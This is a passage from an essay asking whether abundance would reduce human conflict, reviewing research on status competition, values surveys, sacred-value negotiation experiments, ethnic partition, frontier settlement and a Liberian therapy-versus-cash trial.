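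In their fourth study, however, barring 40 of the 100 participants would have raised a seller's profit only if each print cost at least about $2 to supply. A seller who could copy the print for nothing, as the operator of a virtual world can copy a house, would have had no reason to turn away so many. When goods are very cheap to produce, sellers may therefore have less commercial reason to create artificial scarcity, at least on a large scale, even where customers like it.

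Users might also want scarcity for reasons unrelated to other people. A game that gave every player the best sword at the start would leave them little to play for. But a designer can satisfy a wish for difficulty without making anybody lose. In a personal universe, for example, each user could have their own mountain to climb alone. Convincing artificial opponents could also let everyone win, though they would not satisfy a player who wants to beat real people.

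### Many rankings instead of one

The best reply to Hirsch is that a society can have more than one status ranking. In *At least you’re likable*, Willemyns replies to Imas that people compete within separate fields, each with its own idea of excellence. A chef, for example, does not worry about ranking below a senator. The internet let fans of marble racing and flag design find one another, and Willemyns expects AI to create many more such fields by making it cheap to produce things for small audiences.

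If Ana is the best gardener of the three, Ben the best chess player and Cleo the richest, each can be first at something. This helps only if each of them cares most about the field in which they do well. If all three care most about money, Ana is last again. So this solution uses abundance to create more fields, but it also relies on people changing what they want, or at least wanting different things to begin with.

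American happiness data suggest that people compare themselves with others of a similar age, job and region, and not only with the whole country. Trammell notes that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play, although the computers are far better. Human rankings can evidently keep their appeal when machines surpass everyone in them, so automation need not destroy the fields in which people already compete.

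More fields do not make everyone a winner, though. If 1,000 people split into 100 fields of ten, 100 people can come first instead of one, but the other 900 still do not. Willemyns accepts that each field may have a steep hierarchy, in which the best reviewer of fountain pens gets nearly all the attention and the tenth-best gets almost none. She also accepts that wealth, and to some extent fame, carries over from one field to another. A champion marble racer would struggle to enter the art world, for example, but a billionaire can buy a place in it.

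Another reply is that losing need not matter much. If Ana has a good home, medical care and legal protection whatever her rank, her rivalry with Cleo might do little harm. The Swedish survey gives this some support. People cared about having a better car than others, but much less about having a safer one, which suggests they want safety mostly for its own sake. A society could give everyone safety without taking it from anyone. Some competition for rank is also defensive. Parents may outbid their neighbours for a house because the best school is nearby, and they would have less reason to do so if every school were good.

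But people who care about rank may oppose the guarantee. Imas and Madarász cite a finding that the strongest opposition to raising the minimum wage comes from people who earn just above it. A rise would cost them little, but it would lift the people below them to their level. Imas and Madarász also suggest that the pleasure of having what others lack could help explain discrimination, including rules that shut people out of clubs and jobs when there is plenty of room. If so, rivalry over rank can threaten people's livelihoods even when there is enough for everyone, because people slightly higher up may vote against the guarantee.

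Safety is harder to guarantee when the rivals are states. Trammell includes weapons among what he calls contest goods, which are valuable because one side has more of them than the other. If both sides double their forces, neither gains an advantage. And if the larger force almost always wins once armies are big enough, another unit of weaponry keeps its value no matter how many each side already has. The villages could compete to build towers for centuries without anyone getting hurt, but if they competed to build artillery, cheap production would only give them more of it.

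## Do ideological and sacred conflicts soften with wealth?

The villages would still disagree about drink and the shrine even if they gave up their towers and artillery. Growing up in a booming economy seems to make people slightly less likely to think that one person's financial gain is another's loss, but these disagreements aren't about money.

Wealth could still affect such conflicts in three ways. As the upper village got richer, its people might be less bothered by the drinking. Or they might be as bothered as ever but, with fewer worries about the harvest, put more effort into stopping it. Or the lower village might offer to buy the shrine, and the offer might make the upper village angrier. All three could happen in the same valley, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

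### Does security make people tolerant?

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made the best-known argument that wealth changes values. His theory, known as post-materialism, holds that as economies develop and people feel secure, they value obedience to the group less and self-expression and individual freedom more. If it is right, a rich enough upper village should eventually leave the drinkers alone.

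The World Values Survey interviews representative samples of adults around the world, and it asked 40 of its questions about values in all seven rounds between 1981 and 2022. It ran at least two rounds in 76 countries, where 406,185 people took part. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, even though most countries became richer over that period. If wealth led all countries towards the same tolerant values, one might expect the averages to have moved closer together.

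The differences grew most on questions about personal freedom. The spread of national averages increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

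Wealth still matters a great deal. Countries with similar incomes per person have held similar values throughout the period, and income has been the best predictor of which countries have similar values. Differences between countries still grew because the rich Western countries' values moved in the same direction, away from those of most other countries.

Pakistan is also much poorer than Australia, so the contrast between them does not count against Inglehart. Hong Kong and Canada are a better test because both had an income per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both societies became more tolerant as they got richer, which Inglehart would predict, but the gap between them grew by half. Hong Kong's return to Chinese rule in 1997 may be part of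 the reason.

Wealth may make societies more tolerant, but how tolerant they become seems to depend on where they start. Neighbouring countries' values have become more alike, and countries with similar religions have similar values even after allowing for income. In Europe, richer countries' values differ more from the world average, but there is no clear link between wealth and this difference in Asia or Africa.

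The divergence could also be temporary. In the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, it grew from the 1990s to the 2000s but not clearly after that. If tolerance takes a generation or two to follow wealth, countries that got rich later may still catch up.

### Which questions divide a country?

Canada and Hong Kong can differ over homosexuality indefinitely, but people in the same country usually have to agree on an answer because they live under one law.

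Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, looked for divisions of this sort within countries, using answers to 14 questions about sexual and family morality, the economy and democracy. They used k-means clustering to sort each country's respondents into two groups so that answers within each group were as similar as possible. They then measured how far apart the two groups were, how much people within each group agreed, and how equal the groups were in size. By their definition, a country is most polarised when it splits into two equally sized groups that are far apart and internally united.

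Across 247 national samples from 105 countries, each split into two groups, cultural questions such as abortion and homosexuality divided the groups most, and questions about income inequality or state ownership divided them less. More goods would therefore not directly settle the issues that divide people most. This evidence is limited because the method always produces two groups, even in a country with no natural split, and none of the 14 questions was about land or immigration.

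Young and colleagues also compared countries by their score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In less developed countries, a large conservative majority typically faces a small liberal minority. In more developed countries, both groups are more liberal and closer in size, and in the most developed countries, liberals usually outnumber conservatives. Development was not reliably linked to the distance between the groups' views, which was greater in countries with more ethnic diversity.

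This supports Inglehart on which way values move, though it cannot show that development causes the change. It gives less reason to expect people to agree. An evenly divided country might have more open conflict than one with a clear majority, because each side has a real chance of writing the law. But a clear majority does not necessarily make a country contented, since the minority may spend their lives under rules they hate.

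More unequal countries had more disagreement within each group, mainly about the economy and government. This disagreement makes a society less polarised by this measure, because people who agree about abortion may still argue about taxes. If abundance ended the arguments about taxes, each cultural camp might become more united against the other. This is speculative, but Young and colleagues found that polarisation in the United States increased between 1988 and 2024, even as the country grew wealthier.

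### When people can afford to vote on principle

Even if nobody's values change, wealth might make people act on them more. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, propose that values are to voters what yachts are to shoppers. In economics, a luxury good is one that people spend a growing share of their income on as they get richer. In this model, how much a voter favours one party over another is

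(1 − *w*) × material stake + *w* × moral stake,

where *w* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the voter puts on values. The weight rises with income. The model does not assume that poor people have weaker or less extreme values, only that they have more pressing reasons to vote for their own finances.

Suppose there are two American voters. Ray is poor and morally conservative, so he would be better off under the Democrats but shares the Republicans' values. Lena is rich and morally liberal, so the reverse is true for her. The numbers in the table are illustrative, with positive values favouring the Republicans and negative values the Democrats. Everyone's income then grows by the same proportion. This doesn't change the material stakes, because in the model they depend on a voter's position relative to others.

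| | Material stake | Moral stake | Weight on values | Total | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, before growth | −10 | +10 | 0.40 | −2 | Democratic |
| Lena, before growth | +10 | −10 | 0.60 | −2 | Democratic |
| Ray, after growth | −10 | +10 | 0.55 | +1 | Republican |
| Lena, after growth | +10 | −10 | 0.70 | −4 | Democratic |

Before the boom, Ray and Lena vote for the same party, Ray because of his income and Lena because of her principles. The boom leads Ray to vote on principle too, and because he and Lena already disagreed on principle, they now vote on opposite sides.

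To test the central assumption, Enke and colleagues asked 1,198 US voters to divide 100 points among five economic and five social issues according to how much each would affect their vote. Their 2023 draft reports that voters in the highest income category, $150,000 or more, gave each social issue about 13% more points than voters in the lowest, under $10,000. This is a fairly small increase, from about 42 points to about 47 for the five social issues together, and even the richest voters gave slightly more than half their points to economic issues.

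Enke and colleagues used surveys of about 18,000 people from elections between 1988 and 2020, and a separate 2016 survey of about 4,000 people. In both, rich liberals like Lena were about 35% more likely to vote Democratic than poor conservatives like Ray were to vote Republican. Rich liberals therefore voted against their economic interests more often than poor conservatives did.

All these results are correlations across people with different incomes. The researchers did not follow anyone who became richer, so some other difference between rich and poor voters could explain the pattern. The model is also meant to explain why poor conservatives moved to the Republicans. Rising incomes could account for this move in the model, but Enke and colleagues acknowledge that these voters did not get richer and suggest that the parties may have changed their positions instead.

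It is also hard to generalize from American votes to other societies. The United States has two large parties, and each offers a fixed package of economic and social policies. In a country with a party that is both generous to the poor and strict about morals, Ray would not have to choose between his income and his values. Where elections are not free, votes are poor evidence of anyone's priorities. The survey also can't show how people would vote in a world without material worries, because its highest income category starts at only $150,000. If people kept giving values more weight as they got richer, politics in such a world would be almost entirely about values, but nobody has data on that.

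### Six peace deals and three versions of each

Wealth in these studies comes without conditions, but in a negotiation one side offers it in return for something, and the other side may find the offer insulting.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. About half of the students supported Hamas or the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers counted an issue as sacred for those who said that their people should never give it up, however great the benefit. Among the settlers, 46% held the Land of Israel sacred. Among the students, 54% held both Jerusalem and the right of return sacred, the latter being Palestinian refugees' claim to return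 to their former homes in Israel. About 80% of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

Each sample took part in two experiments, each using a different peace deal with two states, one Jewish and one Palestinian. A random third of the participants read a basic version, which required their own side to make a painful concession. Another third read the same deal with an added material benefit. The rest read the basic deal with an added symbolic concession from the other side.

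| Participants | Their own side's concession | Added material benefit | Other side's symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for all wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
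| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their sacred right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, without admitting any refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The US and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
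| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return as legitimate |

Among students and settlers who did not hold the issue sacred, the added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it increased both among those who did. The same happened among refugees who held the right of return sacred. These participants also became more hostile when the benefit was a promise of peace and prosperity instead of money.

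Offering a benefit to people who say that no benefit could ever be enough made things worse, which is more surprising than if they had simply ignored it. Ginges and colleagues suggest that people feel it is morally wrong to measure sacred things on the same scale as ordinary ones, and that a larger offer makes the violation more obvious.

The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by about three-quarters. The researchers designed these concessions to have no practical value. In the settlers' first deal, for instance, Israel would not admit any refugees, so the Palestinians would be giving up a claim that the deal already denied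 them. Participants did not think the symbolic concessions made a deal more likely to work, so the effect seems to come from seeing the other side bear a similar loss.

The deals were hypothetical, and people who were less outraged by a deal could still reject it. The researchers assigned the deals at random but could not do the same with sacred values, so people who held an issue sacred may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected how they reacted to money.

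### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, in *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, report that material offers also backfired in studies of Islamic law in Indonesia, and of Kashmir and the site of the Babri mosque in India. These studies support the earlier research, although several of the same researchers worked on them. However, the paper also reports that in the earlier research, material offers over the right of return backfired even with people who did not classify it as sacred. Some issues may be so central to a community that its members resent an offer of payment whether or not they tell an interviewer the issue is sacred.

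Iran's nuclear programme is an interesting case because it is much newer than the dispute over Jerusalem. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) found that some Iranians treated the programme as sacred, but their small study did not distinguish nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. For *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) therefore ran separate online experiments on energy (1,418 Iranians) and weapons (579 Iranians).

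In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and hand over their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran. A third added the threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. About 14% of participants held nuclear energy sacred, and 13% held nuclear weapons sacred.

Money and threats had similar effects, so the researchers analyzed them together. Among people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either one to the deal lowered approval of it and raised the anger they expected other Iranians to feel. Suspicion that the deal was a trick did not explain these effects. The researchers found no such effects in the weapons experiment.

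These results are weaker than those from the Israeli–Palestinian experiments. The drop in approval was only just statistically significant, and only 193 people held nuclear energy sacred. Only 75 held weapons sacred, so the second experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In a direct comparison of reactions to the two programmes, the difference fell just short of significance for anger and was far from significant for approval. People without sacred values did not respond to the money, although their Israeli and Palestinian counterparts had become less hostile. The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and over 40% lived outside Iran.

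The best-supported conclusion is that a material offer can backfire when people hold an issue sacred, though it doesn't always. This limits the kinds of moral trade that can end such disputes. Paying someone to eat less meat may work well, but paying them to renounce a holy city could leave both sides worse off than if no offer had been made.

### What can an apology do?

Symbolic concessions seem to satisfy political leaders less than they satisfy the public. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) describes interviews with Israeli and Palestinian leaders in early 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without the right of return. When the interviewer added a large amount of American aid to the deal, he answered, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians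 had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, said he would consider a two-state solution if all the main Palestinian factions recognised a Jewish state. But he also wanted new Palestinian textbooks, and borders that would put Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

For these leaders, a symbolic concession could open talks about material issues but not replace them. Atran and Axelrod give the example of Israel in 1951, which was desperately short of money but would have taken compensation from West Germany as an insult. It refused to discuss payment until the German government publicly expressed contrition for the murder of Europe's Jews. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then made a speech acknowledging the suffering of the Jews, though he also claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes. The speech was enough to begin a reconciliation,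 and Germany later paid reparations.

Such gestures can be hard for the side that makes them. Atran and Axelrod point out that letting Muslim girls wear headscarves in state schools would seem a trivial concession to most Americans, but many French people think it would violate the equality on which their republic rests. If the upper village believes the shrine belongs to it alone, recognising the lower village's claim means giving up something sacred too. And people may dismiss an apology they think is insincere, as many in the Arab world did when US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologised for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

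Recognition may make an issue less sacred. Ariel Merari, a former chief hostage negotiator for Israel, told Atran and Axelrod that most Israelis no longer saw ruling the West Bank as a matter of existence once the Palestine Liberation Organization had recognised Israel. But Manekin, Grossman and Mitts later found in *Contested Ground* (2018) that a substantial share of Jewish Israelis, including some supporters of centrist parties, were still attached to the West Bank for reasons other than its material or strategic worth. Attachments to land also vary within a single country. *Uneven ground*, an experiment in Serbia on Kosovo, Bosnia and Montenegro, challenges the common assumption that people support a claim to lost territory most when they hear about its value to national identity.

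### Being rich is different from being paid

These experiments measured how people reacted to an offer of benefits in exchange for something sacred, but they did not make anyone richer. A settler whose income doubled for unrelated reasons would have no offer to resent, so the experiments do not show whether abundance would harden or soften sacred conflicts.

Poverty, at least, does not reliably make people sell what they hold sacred. Atran and Axelrod mention the Lakota Sioux, who are very poor but have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills. The Lakota say that their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. This case adds a real offer to the hypothetical ones.

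Severe material loss did not soften political aims in Gaza either. In *How Gaza Sees the 2023–2025 War*, Atran, Rodriguez-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report interviews with a representative sample of 500 Gazans in January 2025, after more than a year of war. Only about a fifth thought that Hamas best represented Palestinians, far fewer than had supported its rule the previous March. But 47% preferred a solution that would dissolve Israel, whereas before the war only 20% had supported a military solution that could destroy it. That comparison is rough because the two questions were not identical. War brings grief and anger as well as poverty, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

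Sacred commitments can fade, however. Atran and colleagues cite Germany and Japan, whose core values changed after the Second World War. Both countries became rich after 1945, but they had also suffered total defeat and foreign occupation, so the change can't be attributed to wealth alone.

Abundance could even make material offers less useful to negotiators. In the Israeli–Palestinian experiments, material benefits worked mainly on people who opposed a compromise but did not hold the issue sacred. If everyone in the valley were rich, the villagers who would once have accepted a payment for the shrine would have little reason to want it, and the offer would still insult those who hold the shrine sacred.

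## Does separating hostile groups bring peace?

If payment only insults the people who hold the shrine sacred, the villages might still avoid bloodshed by living apart. The islanders of the Archipelago choose to sail to empty land. But real governments have mostly divided land where both sides already lived, usually after a civil war, and many of those who moved were forced to.

### Why mixed populations may be dangerous after a war

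The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann made the best-known case for separation in the 1990s. In *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*, he argued that such wars end stably only when the opposing groups live apart in enclaves they can defend. He thought that war hardens ethnic identities, and that because people can easily tell who belongs to which group, being moderate keeps nobody out of the fighting. Groups that live among each other then face a security dilemma, in which each group's efforts to protect itself look to the other like preparation for an attack.

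Suppose families from both villages share a hamlet after a war. A group that attacks first has an 80% chance of surviving, and a group that waits and gets attacked has a 30% chance. If nobody attacks, everyone survives. If *q* is the chance that the other side will attack, waiting gives a survival chance of 1 − 0.7*q*, so a group that wants only to be safe should strike first once *q* is above 29%. If the groups instead live on opposite banks of a river, where a group under attack survives 90% of the time and an attacker only 50%, waiting is safer however likely each group thinks an attack is.

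Kaufmann (1998), in *When All Else Fails*, recommended separating hostile groups only in the most extreme cases, where mass killing is otherwise almost certain and separation is the lesser evil.

The hamlet example assumes that both sides want only safety. Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, objects that leaders often fight for gain, and a border does not remove that motive. Outside powers can also matter more than where each group lives. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009), in *What's in a Line?*, point to Cyprus, where Greek and Turkish Cypriots largely stopped fighting after an incomplete partition in 1964 because Turkey threatened to invade if anyone attacked the Turkish Cypriots. The war of 1974 began when officers from Greece staged a coup and Turkey invaded.

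### Why do the studies disagree?

Three statistical studies have tested whether partition keeps the peace, and they reach conflicting conclusions from overlapping lists of wars.

| | Sambanis | Chapman and Roeder | Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil wars | 125 | 72 | 145 |
| Partitions | 21 | 7 | 12 on a strict list, up to 22 on a lenient one |
| What counts as partition | Separation, with or without a recognised new state | A recognised new state only | Separation, with or without a recognised new state |
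| Main outcome | Another war | Any renewed violence between the same parties | Another war, including one between new groups |
| Result after two years | No clear effect | Much less violence after partition | No clear effect |

In Sambanis's data, war returned within two years after 5 of the 21 partitions and 27 of the 104 wars without partition, about a quarter of each group. Lower-level violence continued after roughly half of the wars in each group. Partition still made no significant difference to whether war returned once Sambanis controlled for the number of victims, how the war ended, and the country's income and ethnic make-up.

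In *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, Chapman and Roeder (2007) replied that this grouped together very different arrangements. An autonomous region has its own schools, memorials and officials, which its leaders can use to build support for independence, while the central government still claims the territory. Both sides therefore have a reason to fight and the means to do so. Two sovereign states make far fewer decisions jointly. Chapman and Roeder found that violence resumed within two years in 14% of cases after full partition, compared with 50% after separation without recognition, 63% where the country stayed under one government, and 67% after autonomy.

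The 14% is one case out of seven, Palestine, so the result depends heavily on how researchers classify each war. The most important example is Croatia, which won independence from Yugoslavia after a war in 1991. The Serbs of its Krajina region then tried to secede from Croatia and lost in 1995. Chapman and Roeder count the partition as a success because they date it to the end of the second war. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl date it to the end of the first, which makes it a failure and raises the total to two failures in seven. This correction shrinks the estimated benefit of partition by 44% and leaves it barely significant.

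The finding that partition helps also depends on which wars are included and what counts as renewed conflict. Chapman and Roeder's theory concerns wars in which a group wants its own state, but Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl think only 39 of the 72 wars fit this description. In those 39, the benefit of partition is no longer statistically significant. It is also not significant in the full sample when the outcome is another civil war instead of any renewed violence. In Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl's own larger dataset, neither list of partitions shows a significant effect on whether war returns. Countries with higher incomes before the war and faster growth after it were more likely to stay at peace.

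Part of the disagreement is about what partition is supposed to achieve. Chapman and Roeder's measure is better for judging whether two enemies stop fighting. A government deciding whether to draw a border should also consider whether the border will lead another group to start fighting. After Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan in 1971, a separate war began in Pakistan's province of Baluchistan in 1973.

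These studies cannot settle whether partition brings peace, partly because partition did not happen at random. According to Chapman and Roeder, it followed the deadliest wars, which may make it look less effective than it is. They also report that peacekeepers were present after 71% of partitions but only a third of the wars that left one government in charge, which may make partition look more effective than it is. With so few cases, a study could also miss a real benefit. The evidence is enough to reject partition as a general remedy for civil war, but not to show that it never works.

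Defenders of partition can reply that governments seldom do it properly. The political scientist Carter Johnson argues that partition works only if the groups separate almost completely, and his *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War* (2010) reports evidence for a theory of how it can prevent renewed violence. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object that Johnson's earlier work compared complete partitions only with incomplete ones, not with countries that stayed whole. They also doubt that more than a very few partitions, if any, have met the ideal conditions, in which nobody is left on the wrong side and no new disputes arise. Meeting those conditions could require expelling people from their homes, which is a serious harm even if no war follows.

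Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, argues that if major powers support partition once violence reaches a certain level, they encourage movements elsewhere to use violence to claim a state. Sambanis cites research suggesting that partition movements rarely spread between countries, so this effect may be small. Even so, a separation policy that rewards peaceful requests would not give movements this reason to fight.

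### What happened when Britain divided India?

In August 1947, Britain divided its Indian empire into Hindu-majority India and Muslim-majority Pakistan. Roughly 15 million people crossed the new borders. Estimates of the number killed range from about 200,000 to 2 million. Mobs attacked villages, refugee columns and trains, and many people died while trying to reach the side where they were supposed to be safe.

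Even so, partition left Hindus and Muslims far from fully separated. India's 1951 census counted about 35 million Muslims, and Hindus were still more than a fifth of East Pakistan's population. Separation was most thorough in Punjab, where nearly all Muslims left the Indian side and nearly all Hindus and Sikhs left the Pakistani side. It did not bring lasting peace to Indian Punjab, since Sikh militants rebelled against the Indian state in the 1980s.

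A shared religion had also hidden a division within Pakistan, whose eastern and western halves spoke different languages and were separated by India. In 1971 the east fought a war to become Bangladesh. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also link the arrival of Bengali refugees to an insurgency in Tripura, in north-eastern India, and consider the Naga rebellion of 1956 a direct consequence of partition.

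Kashmir was the worst of the disputes that followed. Under British rule, local princes governed hundreds of states, and in 1947 each state had to join India or Pakistan. Kashmir had a Hindu ruler and a mostly Muslim population. He joined India that October, after armed tribesmen invaded from Pakistan, and the two countries went to war. They fought over Kashmir again in 1965, and an insurgency began there in 1989. In 2025, India and Pakistan exchanged missile strikes after an attack on tourists there. Many Kashmiri Muslims had resented their ruler long before partition, so partition did not cause all of the conflict. But it did create the dispute over which country should have Kashmir, and both countries now have nuclear weapons.

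This case counts as a success in the statistics because Sambanis records the war as ending in 1948, with no return to war or lower-level violence in the next two years. That period excludes both the killings of 1947 and the war of 1965.

A defender of partition could reply that Hindus and Muslims were already killing each other in 1946, and that an undivided India might have suffered a longer civil war. No evidence can rule this out. Better preparation might also have saved many lives, since Britain left in a hurry and published the exact border only after independence. But more time would not have changed how intermixed the two populations were or settled which country should have Kashmir.

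### Were earlier frontiers empty?

If the new land were empty, nobody would have to move out to make room or be left on the wrong side of a border. Past frontiers are a poor test of this because most already had inhabitants. The English Puritans who left for Massachusetts in the 1630s got the religious community they wanted, but on other peoples' land. Free and freed black Americans who settled in Liberia from the 1820s escaped white rule, but their descendants ruled over the peoples already there. The United States recognised the Black Hills as Lakota land in 1868, then took the land in 1877 after prospectors had found gold there. Expansion can reduce conflict among settlers while shifting the burden to people who had no part in the decision.

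Distance did not always protect the settlers' own way of life either. In 1847 the Mormons, whose church then practised polygamy, moved about a thousand miles to be left alone. They settled in the valley of the Great Salt Lake, which was beyond the US border and home to Native peoples. But the United States acquired the territory the next year, and many other Americans still cared how the Mormons lived. The government sent an army in 1857 and outlawed polygamy in 1862, and the church officially gave up the practice in 1890.

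The Falkland Islands come closer to being empty land, since they had no native population when Europeans first settled there. Britain and Argentina still fought over them in 1982, and about 900 people died. Britain sent its fleet some 8,000 miles for islands with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. Settling empty land avoids driving anyone out, but two parties can still claim the same piece of it.

### Would settled worlds fight each other?

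As far as anyone knows, other planets and asteroids have no inhabitants to displace, and there are enough of them to give every faction its own. Some fear that settling them would still cause more wars, because the settlements would have no common police, their values could drift further apart with each generation, and each new settlement would be another possible enemy.

With *n* worlds there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could fight. Suppose each pair has a one-in-10,000 chance of going to war in a given year. Ten worlds make 45 pairs, and the chance of a war somewhere is about 0.45% a year. A hundred worlds make 4,950 pairs, and the chance rises to about 39%. But if each of the hundred can reach only its six nearest neighbours, there are 300 pairs and the chance is about 3%. Whether expansion multiplies wars therefore depends heavily on how many other worlds each one can attack.

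On Earth, distance seems to reduce conflict. Chapman and Roeder analysed military disputes between pairs of states from 1886 to 1992. In their model, the odds of a dispute were about 60% lower for states that did not share a border, and each doubling of the distance between two states lowered the odds by about another fifth. States that had split from the same country were not significantly more likely to have disputes than other pairs. However, that comparison controls for distance and shared borders, and partition usually makes the two sides neighbours. Pakistan and Bangladesh have not fought since 1971, but India lies between them.

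These results may not carry over to space. Distance protects states on Earth because sending an army far away is expensive, but very cheap production could greatly reduce that expense. Gartzke also found that rich states are more willing to fight far from home over policy, so distance may offer less protection as states grow richer.

Whether separation brings peace probably depends most on the balance between attack and defence, which is very different for conquering a world than for destroying it. An invader would have to carry everything it needed across space and then defeat people backed by a whole world's industry. An attacker who only wanted to destroy that world might only need to steer an asteroid into it. People in sealed habitats would be especially vulnerable, because damage to the walls or the air supply could kill them all. Spreading a population over many habitats would make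 it harder to wipe out.

Whether separation brings peace also depends on how much warning defenders would have of an attack. Within the solar system, an attack using today's rockets would take months or years to arrive, and defenders could watch it coming. An attack from another star could come with less warning, despite the longer journey. If an attacker 10 light years away launched a projectile at 99% of the speed of light, the projectile would arrive only about 37 days after the light from its launch. Nobody knows whether anyone could build such a weapon, or whether defenders could stop it. Defenders might not know who had fired it, which would make it hard to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

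If destruction is easy and hard to trace, separate worlds would face the hamlet's security dilemma on a much larger scale, and even peaceful ones might strike first out of fear. But if defenders can see and stop most attacks, or can survive them and strike back, distance would work like the river. *Stratified Utopia* relies on this second possibility in predicting that its division of the cosmos will last. There is currently no good reason to be confident in either possibility.

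### What does separation need?

Real partitions suggest four conditions, each of which can fail even when there is plenty of land.

| Condition | Where it failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The parties can divide what they claim | Ethiopia and Eritrea | They fought over territory from 1998 to 2000, only five years after Eritrea became independent |
| People can leave safely | India and Pakistan, 1947 | Mobs killed refugees on their way to the other side |
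| Few people remain on the wrong side | Croatia, 1991 | The Krajina Serbs fought to secede from the new state |
| Neither side tries to control what happens across the border | Somalia and Kenya, 1963–67 | Somalia helped ethnic Somalis in Kenya who wanted to join it |

Wealth can help most with the second and third conditions. A rich society could pay for guarded transport, new homes and compensation, which would make more people willing to go, though some would still refuse to leave the place where their parents are buried. Wealth helps much less with the first condition when both sides want the same holy hill. It could make the fourth harder to meet, because more people could afford to reach a distant community and interfere with it.

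## Can wants be changed, and does it work better than giving resources?

Neighbours separated by a border can still fight if one keeps trying to run the other's affairs, so separation may last only if people stop wanting to interfere. Researchers have run randomised trials of therapy, friendly contact with the other side, and argument as ways to change how people think and behave. One trial also tested the alternative of giving people money.

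### Therapy and cash in Liberia

In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) followed 999 men from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. The country's civil wars had ended in 2003, but the government still worried that young men involved in crime might riot or become mercenaries. The researchers recruited the men, who were 25 on average, in places known for crime and violence.

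A public draw offered about half of the men eight weeks of therapy. After the therapy ended, a second, surprise draw gave about half of all the men $200, roughly three months' earnings. This created four groups: therapy, cash, both, and neither. Before administrative costs, therapy cost $189 per man and the grant $216, so the trial comes close to comparing two uses of the same amount of money.

The treatment drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice harmful automatic thoughts and practise other responses. Groups of 20 met three times a week for three or four hours, and the counsellors visited the men at home or work on other days. Most of the counsellors were former fighters or criminals. They taught the men to control their impulses, plan ahead and deal with anger without violence, and encouraged them to see themselves as ordinary members of society rather than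 outcasts.

The table compares each group with the men who received neither treatment. Each figure is the change in an index of antisocial behaviour, measured in standard deviations. The index includes theft, drug dealing, fighting and carrying weapons.

| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
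| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Therapy with cash had a statistically significant effect all three times it was measured, while cash alone never did. The ten-year effect of therapy alone was just short of significance, but men in both therapy groups reported about half as many thefts and robberies as those who received nothing. Nearly all the benefit was among the quarter of men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start. So treatment can work for a dangerous minority, at least when its members agree to take part.

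The grant made the men better off, but only for a few months. Most of them put it into small businesses such as street trading, and most of these failed within a year because of theft, seizure by the authorities, or misfortunes such as illness. Even while the men had more money, crime did not clearly fall, possibly because the men, unlike Colombia's coffee pickers, could commit crimes without giving up the money.

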